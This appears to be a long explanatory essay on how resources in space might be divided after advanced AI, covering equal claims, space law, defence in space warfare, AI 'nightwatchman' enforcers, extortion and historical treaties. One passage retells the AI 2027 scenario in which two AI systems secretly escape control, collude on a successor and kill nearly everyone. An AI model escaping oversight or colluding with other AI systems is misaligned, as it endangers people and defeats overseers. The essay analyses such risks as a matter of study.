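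Time would also allow people to correct mistakes. *carving up the future* compares an early division of space with the treaty in which Spain and Portugal divided the Americas. They finished negotiating within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493, without proper maps or agreement that he had found a new continent. The essay suggests first ruling out a few things that almost nobody wants, such as immortal sadistic dictators or minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. A treaty could do this long before anyone decided who should own what.

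Waiting has a disadvantage, though, because the likely winners have less reason to share once they know who they are. The parties could avoid this by agreeing early that everyone will have an equal claim, and deciding much later which resources each claim covers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends starting early on a legal framework for property in space, since there may be little time to design one after AI begins to improve itself quickly.

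### The problem of copies

Giving each person an equal share is difficult when people can make more people. Suppose ten billion people are about to divide the next region of space equally, and one of them makes ten billion copies of himself before the count. He and his copies would get half of it. Everyone else would then have a reason to do the same, and the division would start a race to reproduce.

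The rule could treat a person and all their copies as one claimant, so that together they get no more than one stranger does. That would seem unfair, because copies live separate lives and after a thousand years might have little in common except their origin. The same problem arises if a person has thousands of children and raises them to share a single goal. A government could hardly stop parents from passing on their beliefs without violating their rights, and some parents might do it in secret.

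A simpler rule would fix the number of claims at the start, so that newcomers could only inherit from whoever created them. Someone who made a million copies of themselves would then split one share a million ways, without taking anything from anyone else. This would stop the race, but a child from a large family could receive a tiny fraction of what an only child would. Setting aside part of each later release for people with little would help, as long as nobody could collect more of it by creating poor people.

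### Near space for some, distant space for others

Equal shares don't have to contain the same things. Suppose Ruth cares only about the Milky Way, Sam values every galaxy equally, and each owns half of everything. Both gain from a swap that leaves her with the Milky Way and him with the rest.

*Stratified Utopia*, by Cleo Nardo, develops this idea, calling values like Ruth's mundane and values like Sam's exotic. Mundane values include family life, the respect of friends and the protection of holy places such as Mecca or the Ganges, which a site in another galaxy could not replace. These values are satiable, so the people who hold them might get 99 per cent of what they want from 1 per cent of all resources. Exotic values are linear, so the people who hold those would get 99 per cent of what they want from the remaining 99 per cent. The essay imagines space in layers, with ordinary human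 life near Earth and stranger societies farther out.

Many ways of dividing resources could lead to this result. Ruth and Sam could reach it through trade or a negotiated settlement, and a single ruler who cared about both kinds of values might choose it too. Nardo thinks even a war might end this way, because each side would fight hardest for what it cared about most, though the fighting would destroy much of what they were dividing.

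Nardo still gives something like this outcome only about a 5 per cent chance. Both kinds of values have to survive with comparable influence, and their holders have to keep wanting different resources and stick to the division afterwards. An AI system with strange goals could compete for the distant galaxies and make them harder for others to obtain. Ruth might learn enough about physics or artificial minds to start caring about distant places. People who mainly want to outrank their neighbours might also compete for galaxies they had no other use for, although they may prefer scarce things near home, just as rich people today compete for the most expensive houses rather than the heaviest.

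The arrangement could look unfair, since one side gets almost all the stars. Nardo replies that the number of stars is a poor measure of what a share is worth to its owner. That is persuasive as long as Ruth's values don't change. If her descendants come to want what Sam wants, they may feel that she gave away their inheritance, and by then Sam's probes will have left.

Dividing by time instead of distance would create a worse problem. If mundane values had all of space for a million years and exotic values had it afterwards, Ruth's descendants would eventually have to hand over the worlds they lived on, which a border in space never requires anyone to do.

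This kind of division fits poorly with a ban on selling shares, because Ruth and Sam need to trade. The law could let them swap one region for another but forbid sales for money, though a buyer might disguise a sale as a swap. Officials could instead ask people what they value and assign resources accordingly, but Sam would then have a reason to pretend that he also loved the Milky Way, so he could demand something extra for giving it up.

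### What space law allows now

More than a hundred countries, including the United States, China and Russia, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II forbids nations to appropriate any part of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. A country therefore gains no title to a crater by building a base in it, which is the legal opposite of the rule of effective occupation in Africa.

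The treaty is less clear about companies. Some lawyers argue that Article II restricts only nations, while others answer that private ownership of land means little unless a nation enforces it, and that enforcing it would be a form of national appropriation. Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Ownership of material that a company has dug up is a separate question. A 2015 American law allows American citizens to own resources they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would treat the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind, but none of the three countries that have launched people into orbit has joined it.

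The United States took a more assertive position in a presidential proclamation of 3 November 2026. The proclamation sets out American hopes for human settlement of the solar system and beyond (Smith, 2026, *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*). It also asserts a right to settle the solar system under American law, according to Dinner (2026), in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*.

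NASA plans to spend about $20 billion over seven years on a base at the Moon's south pole. Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, distinguishes such an outpost, which government employees would staff in rotation, from a permanent settlement. He writes that private settlements may be easier to reconcile with existing law than public ones. If he is right, governments have a reason to use their countries' companies to race for territory. A settlement wouldn't give its country legal title, but the country could cite it to support a claim in eventual negotiations over how to divide the territory.

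Article II of the Outer Space Treaty also makes a formal partition difficult. If the United States and China divided the Moon, the other parties could reasonably call this national appropriation by agreement. The two countries would need a new treaty or an amendment, or they could leave the existing treaty with one year's notice. Present law discourages early claims but has no procedure for setting shares that everyone would recognise.

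### Claims that may be worth nothing

People who are sceptical about owning galaxies think these rules may never matter, because property depends on somebody with enough power to protect it. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, but they could not stop the Spanish from taking it. A superintelligent AI with goals of its own might likewise ignore human property records, or persuade the owners to sign everything away legally. If there were many such systems, they might respect one another's property but not ours, just as people ignore the territories that dogs mark. Even a kind AI might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it came to power.

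People who defend planning for property accept that nobody gets a galaxy if AI escapes human control, but they think AI might instead work obediently under published rules and national laws. Existing governments and companies would then still be in charge when wealth greatly increased, and they would probably keep the money and property that had served them well. Both outcomes are possible, so a fair rule for dividing space is worth having, but a claim to a galaxy is not a safe investment.

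The sceptical view also changes what people would compete for. People who expect property to survive will try to become rich before superintelligence arrives, while those who expect only power to count will try to control the AI itself. Equal claims to distant galaxies won't discourage the second group unless they believe someone will be able to enforce those claims.

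## What would keep a division settled?

Shares stay fixed only if something can stop each holder from enlarging its own, and an enforcer strong enough to do this to every holder could also take everything for itself. A police force strong enough to stop any thief could likewise rob everyone, but towns can live with this risk because their police answer to courts, voters and a national government. If the great powers divided up space, there would be no higher authority over whoever enforced the division.

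There are three main ideas for avoiding this. Borders might be so easy to defend that nobody needs an enforcer. The holders might build an enforcer that can do nothing except enforce. Or they might share control of enforcement, so that none of them could use it alone.

### Borders that are cheap to defend

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Beren Millidge argues from physics that holding a galaxy takes far fewer resources than conquering one. Millidge imagines a war between our galaxy and Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Each side can use all the energy of its galaxy, the two are about equally strong, and nothing travels faster than light.

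The attacker could use lasers, which give no warning. By Millidge's figures, a beam powered by a galaxy would take about a thousandth of a second to deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart. But the attacker must aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars are still easy to hit because their orbits are predictable, but a habitat that moves at random is much harder. If it changed its speed by one metre per second after the attacker saw it, it could end up about 160 billion kilometres from where the beam was aimed, a thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

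Projectiles can correct their aim on the way, and at 90 per cent of the speed of light, even a small one would destroy whatever it hit. But the defender could see a launch more than 250,000 years before the projectile arrived. Because space is so empty, blinding the projectile's sensors and pushing it slightly off course would be enough to make it miss. An invasion fleet has a harder task because it has to slow down. Its engines would point at the defender and burn for thousands of years. The fleet would then have to face an industrial civilisation using only the supplies it had carried across 2.5 million light years.

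Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually lose more in the war than it could gain. He makes exceptions for an attacker that hates the other side enough to ignore its own losses, and for a young civilisation that still has everything around its stars. A careful defender would move its people and industry into billions of wandering habitats and keep watch indefinitely. Securing its borders this way would limit how its people could live, because it would slow communications and the largest computers, which work best when their parts are close together.

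A physics critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, accepts the conclusion but disputes several of the steps. Light beams spread, so by the standard formula, focusing near-infrared light on a target a few hundred kilometres wide in Andromeda would take equipment about 100 million kilometres across, far larger than the thousands of kilometres Millidge describes. This correction helps the defender. The critique also estimates that deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules. That is a lot of energy, but accelerating the projectile in the first place would take over a million times as much, so the defender would still have a large advantage.

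Assuming that the two sides are equal is a bigger weakness, because it leaves out the case a weak holder would worry about most, in which the attacker has thousands of times its resources.

The defender's advantage is also smaller when the two sides are closer together. Millidge thinks defenders would have only a small edge in a war between neighbouring star systems, where an attacker's information would be years or centuries old instead of millions of years old. Within the solar system, it would be minutes or hours old. Distance therefore protects defenders least where the first division would have to hold, among powers that share a planet and could shoot down one another's rockets at launch.

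Easy defence doesn't produce a fair division. If whoever reaches a galaxy first can hold it for ever, arriving first becomes more valuable, and Millidge says that civilisations should colonise early to maximise their share. A treaty would have to settle who gets what before the race started. Easy defence could then help to preserve that division, but it would preserve the result of an unregulated race just as well.

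### What neighbours could still do to one another

Forethought describes three dangers that would remain even if borders were perfectly safe. Settlers could waste resources racing for whatever is still unclaimed. An owner could do something inside its own territory that destroys everyone else's. An owner could also create suffering on an enormous scale, and the same defences that protect good societies would keep rescuers out.

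The best-known example of a universe-wide hazard is vacuum decay. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, a small region might drop into a more stable state, and the change would spread outwards at close to the speed of light, destroying every atom it reached. Nobody could see it coming or defend against it. According to a footnote in Forethought's article, Damon Binder puts the chance that anyone could trigger this deliberately with the most advanced technology possible at about 25 per cent.

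A hazard like this makes a large number of independent powers dangerous. Suppose 100 million star systems have their own governments, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of setting off such a process, by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent in the first century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. This is the problem of "destroyers" from Forethought's model of power holders, but with societies that change over time, so a government that was harmless when its settlers left home might not stay harmless.

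If vacuum decay is physically impossible, this danger disappears, but the other two don't depend on unknown physics. A commenter on a talk by Carlsmith puts the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at perhaps 80 per cent, and so expects that leaving locust-like competitors alone would lose only about a fifth of the future's value. The commenter still worries about vacuum decay, and about a race to launch probes, which would favour people who don't stop to think.

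### A guardian on every probe

An enforcer in one place couldn't deal with these dangers. Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, notes that past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia. A message to the nearest star would take more than four years. If one galaxy conquered another, neighbouring galaxies might not find out for millions of years, and each would have reason to leave the punishment to the others.

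In *A nightwatchman on every probe*, published in August 2026, Forethought therefore proposes to send the enforcer along with the settlers. Besides the AI Futures Project's plan for space, it credits earlier writers such as Avi Parrack. The scheme would work in roughly this order:

1. Before anyone leaves the solar system, people agree on a short universal code. It protects property and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering. They might delay settlement until technology is nearly mature, so that they know which dangers the code has to cover.
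2. Every probe carries a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, which enforces the code wherever the probe lands.
3. The nightwatchman stays stronger than anyone else in its star system. It watches the growth of industry and checks that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or can't interfere with it.
4. It lets no probe leave without a nightwatchman of its own, and it stops launches that break the rules against racing.
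5. It checks how people use computers and other resources, so that it can stop forbidden projects before they do any harm.
6. If people want to make a contract with someone in another star system, they can ask the nightwatchmen at both ends to enforce it. The nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for shared goods.

The order matters because a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up with the settlers, or might find them too strong for it. Slow probes that can't reproduce would be harmless even without a nightwatchman, but nobody yet knows exactly which probes would be dangerous.

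Contract enforcement would make moral trade possible over great distances. In Forethought's example, Earl, who lives on Earth, wants more copies of himself to exist, and Andy, who lives in Andromeda, wants more hedonium. Earl agrees to make hedonium at home if Andy runs copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl looks much like one running hedonium. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep making hedonium for more than two million years before the news could reach him. A nightwatchman next to Andy's computers could check what they are running.

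The code would leave almost everything else to the residents, who could run a monastery or a casino. It also wouldn't have to last forever. As the universe expands, distant galaxies will lose all contact, and a disaster in one will no longer reach the rest. The nightwatchmen could then switch themselves off. Forethought suggests that most lives might be lived after that point. But nothing would then prevent the residents of an isolated galaxy from filling it with suffering.

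### What could go wrong with the guardians

A nightwatchman would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If people settled a billion galaxies with a million star systems in each, they would need 10¹⁵ nightwatchmen. If each had one chance in a trillion of ever failing, about a thousand would fail. Forethought wants the expected number of failures across the whole future to be far below one. Neighbours could probably contain a thousand rogue systems that only tried to seize territory, as long as space favoured defenders, but they couldn't contain even one that could start vacuum decay.

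Using several designs would protect better against dangers that stay local but worse against those that spread. Suppose any design has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw. If every nightwatchman has the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all fail, and otherwise they all work. If people use 100 independent designs equally often, the chance that they all fail is almost zero, but there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one design is flawed, and each flawed design would affect about 1 per cent of all star systems.

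The code itself could be wrong. A universal code written in 1700 to protect property would have protected the ownership of slaves, and no later movement could have abolished slavery. Forethought calls its own proposal a lock-in event for this reason. If the code covers too much or is too hard to change, it could prevent moral progress. If it covers too little, people will find ways around it, and if it is easy to change, the wrong people may change it.

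Forethought would let legitimate authorities send the nightwatchmen new rules, for example after a universal vote. But whoever controlled those messages, such as a captured government on Earth, could order every nightwatchman to do almost anything, and the settlers would be too weak to refuse. Updates would also take millions of years to reach other galaxies, and the expansion of the universe would eventually stop them from reaching the most distant ones.

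Even perfect guardians would have to watch people, though Forethought suggests they could be less strict about rules that are less dangerous to break, such as tax laws. Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with such powers, because equipment for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. Its support for the plan therefore depends on whether people can build AI systems that provably enforce the universal code and nothing else.

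The proposal would leave an enormous concentration of force in every star system, designed so that nobody could direct it. If that worked, it would answer the worry about the police who rob everyone, because these police would be unable to rob anyone. But the guarantee has to come before the nightwatchmen are in place, because afterwards no one would be strong enough to correct a mistake that the nightwatchmen didn't recognise.

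### Building one AI to keep a treaty

*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, shows how such a guarantee might fail. In one of its endings, the United States and China have built up large arsenals of AI-designed weapons by 2029 and agree to stop. Their AI systems jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. Each country replaces its own AI with Consensus-1 under international inspection.

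The gradual replacement is a clever answer to the commitment problem. If one side cheats after each has replaced 30 per cent of its systems, it has to fight those systems, which already enforce the treaty, as well as everything its rival has. Cheating becomes more hopeless as the replacement proceeds. Either side could hide a few data centres at the start, but its own machines would later help to find them.

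In the story, inspectors confirm that both countries have installed the same AI, Consensus-1. But the two AI systems that designed it had secretly escaped their makers' control, and they built it around a compromise between their own goals. The treaty holds between those two systems, the only parties that understood it, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone. Confirming that both sides run the same enforcer verifies very little if inspectors can't tell what its goals are.

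Consensus-1 has broader aims than a nightwatchman, which would only forbid a few things. Consensus-1 runs the economy and decides what flourishing means, so even a well-meaning version would make most of the important decisions. But with either one, people have to get the design right before they give up the power to change it.

The legal proposal *Treaty-Following AI* would concentrate less power, because no single system would have authority over all the states. Each state would keep its own AI agents but build them to obey the treaties it had signed. If a general ordered such agents to cross an agreed border, they would refuse. But each state would need proof that the others hadn't kept some agents in reserve that would disobey the treaties. Courts would also have to decide how an AI should interpret an ambiguous treaty and who is responsible if the AI misinterprets it.

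### Can several enforcers check one another?

James Madison wrote about a similar problem in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), one of a series of essays urging New Yorkers to support the new American constitution. A government has to be strong enough to control the people it governs and also control itself. Madison thought elections were the main safeguard but not a sufficient one. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," and wanted separate branches of government whose officials had both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the other branches.

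Checks and balances could work without any contest over shares of power. A president can veto a bill but can't take over the Senate's votes. Each branch needs enough power to defend its own position, but doesn't need a chance to take over another's. Madison also relied on society having so many different interests that a majority would find it hard to unite against a minority. A partition would preserve the variety this requires.

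But his officials were ambitious, and ambitious people try to expand their power as well as defend it. American presidents have gained a great deal of power since 1788, often because Congress let them. Checks work only while the people who operate them want different things. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that politicians are usually more loyal to their party than to their branch. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, Congress has little reason to resist the president.

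A joint enforcer could divide power more strictly by requiring several keyholders to approve any use of force. Suppose each of five keyholders independently has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abuse and a 10 per cent chance of refusing a necessary action.

| Approvals needed | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a necessary action fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
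| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If every holder has a veto, abuse is very unlikely, but so is prompt action. In Poland's parliament, for example, any single deputy from the mid-seventeenth century onward could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign governments bribed deputies, Poland could rarely raise taxes for a larger army, and by 1795 its neighbours had divided the whole country among themselves.

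One remedy is different thresholds for different decisions. Launching a probe can usually wait, so it could require four or five approvals. Stopping an experiment that might destroy the galaxy is urgent, so two approvals might be enough, with compensation if those two keyholders turn out to be wrong. The figures in the table also depend on the keyholders making mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same AI adviser, a single fault could make five approvals no safer than one.

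The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* relies on a rougher balance. In its plan, governments let dozens of companies catch up with the leading AI developers, publish all AI research and accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which an attempt to break away would put everyone's computing hardware at risk. This may prevent any one power from dominating during a dangerous period, but it depends on the ability to do harm. A critic of the deal notes that a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", would decide which ways of training AI are too unsafe. The critic objects that real agreements and constitutions are supposed to limit the use of brute force, not just inform it. Weighting nations by clout also gives each of them a reason to seek more of it, and a settlement should end that kind of race.

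Votes among keyholders would be useless between galaxies, because collecting them would take millions of years. Each star system could instead have several guardians designed by different groups, and most of them would have to agree before using force. This combines Madison's idea with Forethought's and would offer some protection against a single flawed design. It fails if the guardians have more in common with one another than with the people they protect, as the American and Chinese systems did in *AI 2027*.

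### When one neighbour grows faster

Fixed borders don't keep the owners equally strong. One owner may fill its territory with gardens while another fills the same amount of space with factories, and the second could eventually overpower the first without having taken anything from it beforehand. Dividing the solar system could produce this problem quickly, because the Sun has 99.8 per cent of the system's mass and supplies nearly all its energy. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* includes a scenario in which one country slowly and secretly invests an enormous amount in space industry, until nobody can catch up.

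Suppose two neighbours start with equal strength, but one grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 2 per cent. After 50 years, the first is about 44 times as strong as the second. If an attacker needs 10 times the defender's strength to win, the slower neighbour is safe for about 30 years. If an attacker needs 1,000 times, it is safe for about 91 years. Making defence 100 times more effective therefore adds only about 60 years.

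Growth inside a fixed territory can't continue forever, though. Once both neighbours use all their matter and energy as well as physics allows, their strength depends on the size of their shares. The dangerous period is before then, when one may be far ahead. A division would be safest if it also limited armed strength during that period, or if a common enforcer grew along with the strongest holder. Otherwise the slower neighbour would have to replace its gardens with factories to keep up, and much of the rivalry would return.

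The faster neighbour may also change as it grows. Forethought warns that even a democracy that came to dominate the world after the arrival of human-level AI could turn into an autocracy, because its rulers would no longer need people to work or fight for them. A settlement that relied on one country's good character would be vulnerable to this change. Forethought suggests developing advanced AI through a multinational project, or giving democracies other than the United States a larger role in making computer chips, but it accepts that such measures could encourage an arms race.

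### Threats that never cross a border

An owner can also put pressure on its neighbours without growing or attacking. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought imagine Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. She can carry out the threat entirely inside her own territory. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

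Extortion is different from moral trade, where both sides think the exchange has improved the world. The two can look alike because in each case Alice receives something for treating animals well. The difference depends on what she would have done if Bob weren't there. If she would have kept the animals anyway, the trade improves how she treats them, but if she plans to hurt them only because he cares, she is extorting him.

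Never paying may not protect Bob. Alice would have no reason to threaten him if she knew he would refuse, but she may face many people like him without knowing which of them will pay. Suppose she demands 20 from each, carrying out a threat costs her 1, and she has to carry out every failed threat to keep her reputation. Threatening them is then profitable as long as more than one in 21 pays. If one in ten pays, she makes money and carries out nine threats for every one that succeeds. A few people who pay can therefore cause a lot of harm to those who don't.

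Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even rare executed threats could destroy much of the future's value, because bad things may weigh more heavily than good ones. Some moral views count suffering as worse than an equal amount of happiness is good. It may also turn out to be much cheaper to make something terrible than something wonderful. Suppose each unit of resources that people use well adds 1 to the value of the future, and each unit that they spend on executed threats subtracts *w*. If threats take up a fraction *f* of all resources, the total for each unit of resources is

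(1 − *f*) − *wf*,

which falls to zero when *f* = 1/(1 + *w*).

| How much worse a bad unit is than a good unit is good | Share of resources spent on threats that cancels all the good |
|---|---|
| Equally weighty | 50% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

Some views make the problem worse by limiting how much good things can count, so that once enough happy lives exist, more of them add almost nothing. If bad things count separately and have an equally large limit, a vast civilisation would probably reach both limits, and the future would be worth nothing overall. If bad things have no limit, those in a small fraction of a huge universe could outweigh everything good in it. But if the view weighs good and bad together before applying the limit, and doesn't give the bad much more weight, a few executed threats would hardly matter.

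Good people could lose a great deal even if nobody carried out a threat. They are probably less willing than others to make threats, so resources would tend to flow from them to people with fewer scruples. A division might then keep every border in place while most of what the land produced went to extortionists. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats closely, and there is little public writing on the subject, partly because explaining how extortion works might encourage it. They don't estimate how often threats would occur, but they think preventing them is worth large sacrifices, because the losses would be so great according to so many moral views.

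An enforcer could help by banning the most effective threats. Under Forethought's code, Alice couldn't create astronomical suffering for any reason, so she couldn't credibly threaten to. But people abhor different things. A believer might pay to prevent a galaxy of blasphemous statues, and a nature lover might pay to save a forest on a planet they will never visit. A code that banned everything somebody abhors would leave no room for differing values, since many people abhor one another's religions.

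The code could instead ban doing something *because* another person would hate it, but then the enforcer would have to judge motives. Alice might claim that she had always wanted the statues. Someone might even change their own desires to make such a claim true. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt whether all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or whether it would last.

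A nightwatchman that enforced every contract would also make extortion easier. Alice's threat works only if Bob believes she will carry it out, and an unbreakable contract to do so would make it completely believable. The nightwatchman would therefore have to refuse any contract that commits someone to do harm if a third party doesn't pay. It would also have to recognise such contracts when they are disguised, for example as a commission for a sculpture.

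## What have past divisions achieved?

Rivals have divided oceans, churches and fish stocks for centuries without superintelligent guardians, and some of their agreements lasted for generations. None covered anything as large as space, but they show where a settlement is likely to fail.

### A line through the Atlantic

On 7 June 1494, Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided newly found lands along a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal could claim lands east of the line, and Spain could claim those to the west. Pope Julius II confirmed the treaty in 1506 but couldn't have forced either king to obey it, so the two countries respected the line only as long as each gained more by doing so than by fighting over it.

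Spain and Portugal largely respected the Treaty of Tordesillas, although its terms were vague. It didn't specify which of the Cape Verde Islands to measure from, and sailors had no reliable way to find their longitude. It also didn't say where the boundary ran on the far side of the world, so both countries claimed the Moluccas, the source of the world's cloves. In the 1529 Treaty of Zaragoza, Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats to give up the Spanish claim, and the two countries drew a second line east of the Moluccas. Modern measurements show that the islands were already on Portugal's side, but the payment was still much cheaper than a war.

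Settlers gradually crossed both lines, especially while the two countries shared a king, from 1580 to 1640. Portuguese colonists moved far into the interior of Brazil, and Spain colonised the Philippines, which were on Portugal's side of the second line. In the 1750 Treaty of Madrid, the two governments abandoned the old lines and mostly recognised what each already held. The treaty kept the peace for a while, but it rewarded whoever had ignored the boundary.

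France and England had not signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, and they denied that a pope or two kings could close the Americas to them. French privateers attacked Spanish ships. In 1559 French and Spanish negotiators reached an oral understanding that French ships could sail beyond a certain line at their own risk, so fighting could continue in the Caribbean while the two countries were at peace in Europe. The English, French and Dutch later founded colonies on land that the treaty had assigned to Spain.

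The treaty did little to preserve diversity. It kept two Catholic monarchies from fighting each other while they conquered peoples whose ways of life differed from theirs far more than the two monarchies differed from each other. Those peoples had no part in the treaty and didn't recognise it.

The Treaty of Tordesillas shows that two powers can keep a rough bargain for a long time with no authority above them. But Spain and Portugal each had plenty to conquer on their own side, and neither could easily have policed the other's side. If the United States and China divided the solar system, the agreement might hold between them for similar reasons but still fail to restrain a third country, a company or an AI system that hadn't agreed to it.

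### Two attempts to share Germany

The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of Germany, consisted of several hundred territories under an elected emperor with limited power. After the Reformation, Catholic and Lutheran princes fought, but neither side won a lasting victory. They agreed in the Peace of Augsburg of 1555 that each prince could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory. Subjects who disagreed with his choice could sell their property and leave.

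The agreement left out Calvinists, who had few followers in Germany at the time. In the 1560s the ruler of the Palatinate became a Calvinist. He was one of the seven princes who elected the emperor, so one of the most powerful men in the Empire now had a religion that the peace didn't protect.

Church lands caused even more trouble. Many Catholic bishops ruled territories, and under Augsburg a bishop who became a Protestant had to give up his position so that the land would stay Catholic. Lutherans never accepted this rule, and the treaty didn't make clear who would enforce it. In 1582 the archbishop of Cologne converted and tried to keep his territory. He was also one of the seven electors, and his conversion would have given Protestants a majority. Bavarian and Spanish troops helped install a Catholic in his place, in a war that lasted until 1588. Because a change of faith in one territory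 could shift control of the whole Empire, it was very hard for the other side to leave that territory alone.

The Empire's courts were supposed to settle such disputes, but Catholics and Protestants increasingly disagreed about how the courts should work. The emperor could not be a neutral enforcer because he was a Catholic prince himself. In 1629, while winning the Thirty Years' War, Emperor Ferdinand II ordered Protestants to return all the church lands they had taken since 1552. The Peace of Augsburg had still given most of Germany more than 60 years without a general religious war, a considerable achievement for such an incomplete agreement.

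The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the war in 1648, instead entitled whoever had held church property on 1 January 1624 to have it back in most of the Empire, and let people worship publicly wherever they had done so in that year. The date was a compromise between the Protestants, who had wanted one in 1618, before their defeats, and the emperor, who had wanted a later one. Because it had already passed, it gave nobody a reason to seize more before signing.

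The Peace of Westphalia in 1648 also included Calvinists, and under it a prince who converted could no longer change his subjects' religion. When the elector of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to become king of Poland, Saxony stayed Lutheran. In the territory of Osnabrück, Catholic and Lutheran bishops took turns ruling.

Several parties helped enforce the Peace of Westphalia. When the Imperial Diet, the Holy Roman Empire's assembly, considered religious questions, its Catholic and Protestant members could meet separately, and neither group could outvote the other. France and Sweden guaranteed the treaty, which discouraged cheating but also gave them an excuse to interfere. Disputes continued, but they were easier to contain. In 1651 the elector of Brandenburg invaded the neighbouring duchy of Berg in a quarrel over church property. Two civilians died and soldiers captured some cows in the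 conflict, known as the Düsseldorf Cow War, but it ended in a settlement within months.

The religious division lasted until the wars with Napoleon. In 1803 secular rulers took over nearly all the territories that bishops had governed, and the Empire itself ended in 1806. Catholic and Protestant regions survived, though the Westphalia settlement protected only three churches and did not cover most of the emperor's own lands. The settlement also did not prevent wars fought for other reasons. For example, Prussia seized largely Catholic Silesia from Austria in 1740 because it wanted the territory.

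Westphalia is an imperfect guide for powers with no institutions in common, because the Empire had shared courts and a Diet, but its rules don't depend much on them. Independent powers could also divide things by who held them on a past date, include groups that are still small, and prevent a single conversion from changing the balance. These rules were hard to apply when something new appeared, since nobody could have held it in 1624. A permanent division of space would face the same problem whenever somebody found a valuable new use for part of it.

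### Antarctica, where nobody gave up a claim

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own.

Twelve countries, including all of these, signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. They left open the question of who owned what and agreed that all of them could use the continent. Under Article IV, no country gives up an existing claim, but none can make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force. Nothing a country does there during that time can strengthen its own claim or weaken another's.

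Building a base in Antarctica gives a country no title to the land around it, just as on the Moon under the Outer Space Treaty, and this removes most of the reason to rush. The Antarctic Treaty also bans military bases and weapons tests, and countries with a vote can inspect any station at any time. Members can therefore see what the others are doing even though no authority stands above them.

The Antarctic Treaty has lasted well. Britain and Argentina stayed in it while they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and did not extend the war to Antarctica. But the treaty hasn't removed every kind of competition. Countries that joined later can vote only if they carry out substantial research there, for instance by building a station, so some have an incentive to build one for political reasons. A country with a territorial claim may also want stations in case the treaty ever ends.

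Antarctica was a relatively easy case because almost nobody could make money from the land. Since 1998 a further agreement has banned mining, and from 2048 any voting member can ask for a conference to review how it is working. If mining there became very profitable, governments might be less willing to accept the ban. Mining asteroids and lunar ice may become that profitable much sooner.

The Antarctic Treaty is the closest of these cases to an agreement between great powers with no state above them, but it preserves peace without giving anyone a share of the land. Nobody can found a monastery, a city or a new kind of society on a piece of Antarctica and rule it as they like. A similar treaty for space could give countries more time to negotiate, but people would get few of the benefits of pluralism until space was divided.

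### How dividing a catch stops a race

The statistics are better for fishing, because there are thousands of fisheries and only some have divided their catch. To prevent overfishing, a government often starts by limiting the whole fleet's catch and closing the season when the boats reach the limit. Suppose 100 identical boats share a limit of 1,000 tonnes, and each can catch one tonne a day. The season lasts 10 days, and each boat lands 10 tonnes.

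If one owner buys equipment that doubles her daily catch, she lands almost 20 tonnes, and everyone else lands slightly less than 10. If all the owners copy her, the season lasts five days and each lands 10 tonnes again, but they all have to pay for the equipment. This is another version of the contest in which rivals spend more and more without changing the odds. Off Alaska, crews raced so hard for halibut that by the early 1990s the season in the main areas lasted only two or three days a year.

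A government can stop this by giving each owner a right to 1 per cent of the total. Faster equipment no longer increases anyone's share, so crews can wait for good weather and high prices. Economists call such rights catch shares, and the most common kind is the individual transferable quota, which its owner can sell. Each quota is a percentage, so it becomes more valuable as the fish recover, and owners have a reason to support a careful limit.

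Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, compiled records of 11,135 fisheries around the world from 1950 to 2003. By 2003, 121 had individual transferable quotas. A fishery counted as collapsed in a given year if its catch was less than a tenth of its highest recorded catch up to that year. About 27 per cent of the world's fisheries were collapsed by this measure in 2003, but the rate was about half as high in those with quotas as in the rest.

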